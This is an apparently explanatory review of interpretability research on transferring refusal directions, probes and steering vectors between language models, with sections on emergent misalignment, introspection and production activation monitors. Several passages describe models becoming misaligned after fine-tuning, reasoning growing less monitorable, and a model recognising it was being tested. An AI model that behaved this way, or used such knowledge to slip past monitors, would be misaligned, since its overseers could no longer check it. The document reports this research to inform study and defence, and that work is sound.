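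When a method, a finding or a mechanism transfers to another model, that is little evidence that the other two will. Methods used on GPT-2 small located the important heads in Chinchilla 70B, but the researchers couldn't fully explain what those heads represented. A method can also fail in a model where the finding behind it holds, which may explain some of the poor results of steering methods across 36 models. A steering vector can work in two models that process it differently.

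### Moving a tool between open-weight models

Armstrong and colleagues published the largest test of tool transfer in November 2026. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and moved tools from each model to every other, which gave 110 ordered pairs.

To translate a tool from one model's activations to another's, the researchers ran both models on the same prompts and recorded the activation at the last token. They then fitted a linear map from the source model's activation $x$ to the target's activation $y$:

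$$y \approx xW + b$$

The map was fitted with ridge regression, which keeps the entries of $W$ small unless the data supports larger ones. Fitting it requires no labels, only text that both models can process.

They carried three tools through these maps:

- The refusal direction is the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as one to name three programming jobs.
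- The correctness direction comes from 50 questions with labelled answers. It scores each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question, and the highest score wins.
- The sentiment probe separates positive from negative reviews.

To measure transfer, they compared each carried tool with the one they had built in the target model itself:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

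$E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, or the share of questions that the tool answers correctly, and $E_0$ is the same figure without the tool. In an invented example, a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts normally, 82% with its own direction and 42% with a carried one. Recovery is (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%. A value above 100% means the carried tool had a larger effect than the target's own tool.

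Recovery depended heavily on the text used to fit the map. The "general" map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. A second version added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on, such as harmful and harmless instructions for the refusal direction.

| Map or control | Refusal added | ARC answers | TruthfulQA answers | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
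| General and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The first three columns of figures show recovery, where a negative value means the tool picked worse answers than the model's ordinary scoring did. The sentiment column shows plain accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

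The random directions had the same magnitude as the real tools but did not cause refusal, so a large intervention is not enough by itself to make a model refuse. The random source direction is the more demanding control because it passed through the same map as the real direction.

With only 16 harmful and 16 harmless extra prompts, the refusal direction averaged 102% recovery, although the weakest of 500 runs reached only 44%. Model size generally made little difference. The direction from Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B with 101% recovery, and the direction from the 70B model steered the 1B model with 96%. On ARC, however, tools from the two smallest models sometimes failed badly, while those from models with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more.

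The correctness and sentiment tools were also moved between base and instruction-tuned models. When the data used to fit the map included task prompts, average recovery was 93–101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61–92% for ARC. This is some of the best evidence that post-training need not break a tool, though it covers only four base models and one seed.

The practical value of transfer depends on the tool. Someone who has the 32 extra prompts for the refusal direction can build it directly in the target model, with 97% recovery. Transferring it therefore saves no work, but the success of the transfer is evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways. Transferring the correctness and sentiment tools does save work, because without labels, the best direction the researchers could find in the target model was worse than ordinary scoring on ARC and 22 points worse than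 the native probe on sentiment.

### The coverage score

Ridge regression explains why the choice of prompts matters so much. If the source activations in the map's training data never vary along some direction, the regression has no way to learn what that direction corresponds to in the target, and the map sends it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues measure how much of a tool survives. If $X$ holds the source activations, with their average subtracted, and $\delta$ is the tool in the source model, the coverage score is

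$$c=\frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|},\qquad S=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Along a direction in which the training activations have total squared spread $s$, multiplying by $S$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. If $s$ is nine times $\lambda$, 90% survives. If $s$ is zero, nothing does. A score near 1 means that the training prompts vary strongly along the whole tool.

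The researchers also proved a bound. Suppose the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, plus noise. The angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the native one, averaging over the noise, then satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the two models and the tool. The average score for refusal was 0.88 with the general map and 0.995 with task prompts. In the best case, $\kappa=1$, those scores limit the angle to about 28° and 6°. When $\kappa$ is large the bound can become too loose to be useful.

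In the experiments, refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for the refusal and correctness directions, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe.

The ARC result shows that coverage depends on more than topic. The general map recovered only 16%, even though the general prompts included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained only questions, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

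Coverage is more useful for judging prompts than for judging models. Among refusal pairs using the general map, it had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.05). To choose a source model, the researchers inserted mapped activations into the target model and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

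Fitting such a map requires the target model's activations, so nobody can do it for a model they can reach only through an ordinary API. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test any closed production models. None of the 11 models they used has mixture-of-experts layers or was trained for long reasoning. The researchers also tested only linear directions and probes, not SAE features or circuits.

### Why other attempts did worse

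Some of the same researchers had previously found that maps between models fail across domains, and extrapolation beyond the data used to fit the maps accounts for this well. In the new experiments, a map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that domain, but on the other eight domains it did much worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains explained 47%.

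The coverage account fits a failure that *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reported less completely. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which can cause bad behaviour on unrelated prompts, and counted how many of 115 answers contained unwanted code. In each model, Syed subtracted the average change in activations that fine-tuning had caused. This removed code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model. In three of the four models, random directions had much less effect.

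Syed then mapped each model's direction into the others. Six of the 12 mapped directions removed code from 13 to 46 answers, but in all six cases, at least one control direction of the same length had at least half the effect. Without those controls, the study would have seemed to support transfer.

Armstrong and colleagues' coverage account may explain part of this result, though they don't apply it to this case. Syed fitted the maps only on activations from before the insecure-code training and on the same 115 prompts, so the data may have varied little along the direction that training created. Poor coverage would make the mapped direction inaccurate, but it wouldn't explain why a random direction also worked. Syed suggests that the target models were sensitive to disturbance in general. The vectors' length may also have contributed, because Syed applied them without scaling them to the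 target's residual stream, while Armstrong and colleagues used the smallest strength at which the target's own direction worked.

Agarwal's 2026 study of cross-architecture steering had mixed results. It transferred concept directions between five models, covering 20 ordered pairs. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* reports that translated directions produced the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A baseline scored 65.7%, so this measure barely distinguishes the conditions.

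Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal found transfer worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that. In their own study, the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect once the map included task prompts, so small size does not prevent every tool from transferring. Refusal may be easier to transfer than Agarwal's concepts. Repeating Agarwal's study with maps that better cover the task prompts would show whether poor coverage caused the worse results in small models.

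A tool's purpose also affects how well it transfers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so they sent it forward through the map from model A to model B. A probe turns an activation into a score, so to use A's probe on B one has to translate B's activations back into A's space first. With $M$ for the map's matrix, the two rules are

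$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

The maps were fitted on neutral text. Probes carried across by the maps kept 81–91% of the native probe's advantage over guessing, while steering kept a smaller share of its effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance, so this is only a tendency. It resembles the results for the general map above, where the refusal direction lost more than the sentiment probe did. Nobody has checked whether adding task prompts would close the gap in these models.

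*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives examples of steering vectors that almost entirely failed to transfer between models in the same family. Steering Gemma 2 2B with its own vectors succeeded 31% of the time for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, but vectors transferred from Gemma 2 9B succeeded only 1% and 2% of the time. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. The maps between the models may have been trained on too little text in the rarer languages, or the models may represent those languages less similarly.

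### Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most direct evidence about production models comes from their developers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers develop a method on an 18-layer model. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate them. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting "attribution graph" is a hypothesis, which they test by changing features in the original model. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

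In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a production model at the time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When it wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line. The researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples don't represent the model's behaviour in general.

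Outsiders can't rerun the analysis on Haiku, but they have repeated the method on other models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained transcoders with about 590,000 features for GPT-2 small and used them to trace a simple mechanism. Before releasing its own tools, Anthropic used them to study multi-step reasoning and how different languages are represented in two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, describes further replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

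The method has therefore transferred well, but the findings have transferred less consistently. Hanna and Ameisen rarely found Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters planning a line around its rhyme. It is unclear whether this reflects the models' size, their training or the quality of the transcoders.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE on GPT-4o, a production model, and found a "toxic persona" feature linked to the same kind of misalignment that Syed studied. The feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, but misaligned answers appeared only when somewhere between 25% and 75% was. The broad finding that this misalignment comes with a readable internal change therefore holds in both GPT-4o and Syed's small open-weight models. But nobody has shown that the GPT-4o feature and Syed's directions represent the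 same thing, and narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces of its own.

### Introspection in Claude and in open-weight models

Research on introspection shows that part of a finding can replicate while another part doesn't. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's activations. He told the model that someone might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the right concept. It reported the injection immediately, before its own text could have revealed the concept.

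*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false positives when nothing was injected. The success rate is low, but with so few false positives, the successes are hard to dismiss as guesses.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the core result in an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found signs of it in two other models. The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, and asked about it later. The Qwen model usually denied noticing anything, but its probabilities for possible answers still shifted after an injection. Researchers who read only the model's replies, as in the work on Claude, could have reported a failed replication.

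Open-weight models do less well at naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two of the largest and found that they could detect that a concept had been injected, but their wrong guesses were unrelated to it, and the most common one in both models was "apple". The paper argues that correct guesses occur because steering a model toward a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept.

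That explanation could apply to Claude too. The speed of Claude's reports is evidence that it detected something, but not that it identified the concept by introspection. The detection result therefore has good support in models from different developers, while the naming result remains disputed. Post-training may also matter, since *Latent Introspection* cites work in which base models lacked the ability. A closed model's post-training is among the hardest things for outsiders to reproduce.

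### Monitors in production

Developers have begun to use interpretability to monitor deployed models as well as to study them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team says that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

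One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

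These monitors are evidence that a method can be useful on a production model without a full account of the model's circuits, but they don't confirm findings from research models. A monitor can work by detecting a signal that goes along with bad behaviour, even if nobody knows how the model produces that behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk from Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of what is useful. As an influential example, the speaker names Anthropic's use of simple steering to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

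Methods developed on closed models can also be used on open-weight ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages measurements over many token positions, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations, fits each group separately and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and a demonstration on the open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B, so outsiders can test the method even though they can't test Anthropic's monitors.

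### Open-weight models as substitutes

Outsiders who want to learn about a closed model usually have to study an open-weight one instead. The substitute must at least have the ability being studied, and benchmark scores give a first check of this. The introspection tests are an encouraging example, since some open-weight models could detect an injected concept, as Claude did.

If a method fails on a strong open-weight model, developers have good reason to check it before relying on it for their own models. A mechanism is more likely to exist in a closed model if it appears in open-weight models from several developers.

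Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, not how it does it. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of similar size appear to recall facts in different ways, which researchers could discover because the models' weights are public. Outsiders could not discover such a difference between an open-weight model and Claude, whose weights are not public. Changes in how much reasoning Claude and GPT models write down suggest that even an earlier model from the same developer may be a poor substitute for a production model.

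The available tools also limit the choice of substitute. Neuronpedia uses the open-source library NNsight to study gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and says that Anthropic's circuit-tracing library now works with any model in the popular Transformers format once someone writes a simple mapping. The circuit-tracing library still needs transcoders trained for each model. An outsider who wants ready-made SAEs or transcoders is therefore limited to models that already have them, which may not include the most capable open-weight model.

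The choice of substitute should therefore depend on which difference from the production model might change the result. For a claim about long reasoning, a smaller reasoning model may be more informative than a larger model that wasn't trained to reason. For a claim about mixture-of-experts layers, gpt-oss is a better choice than Llama 3.3 70B, which has none. Researchers can't use an open-weight model to test the effect of a company's undisclosed post-training. The developer would have to run that test, and outsiders can make this easier by publishing their prompts, code and predicted results in advance.
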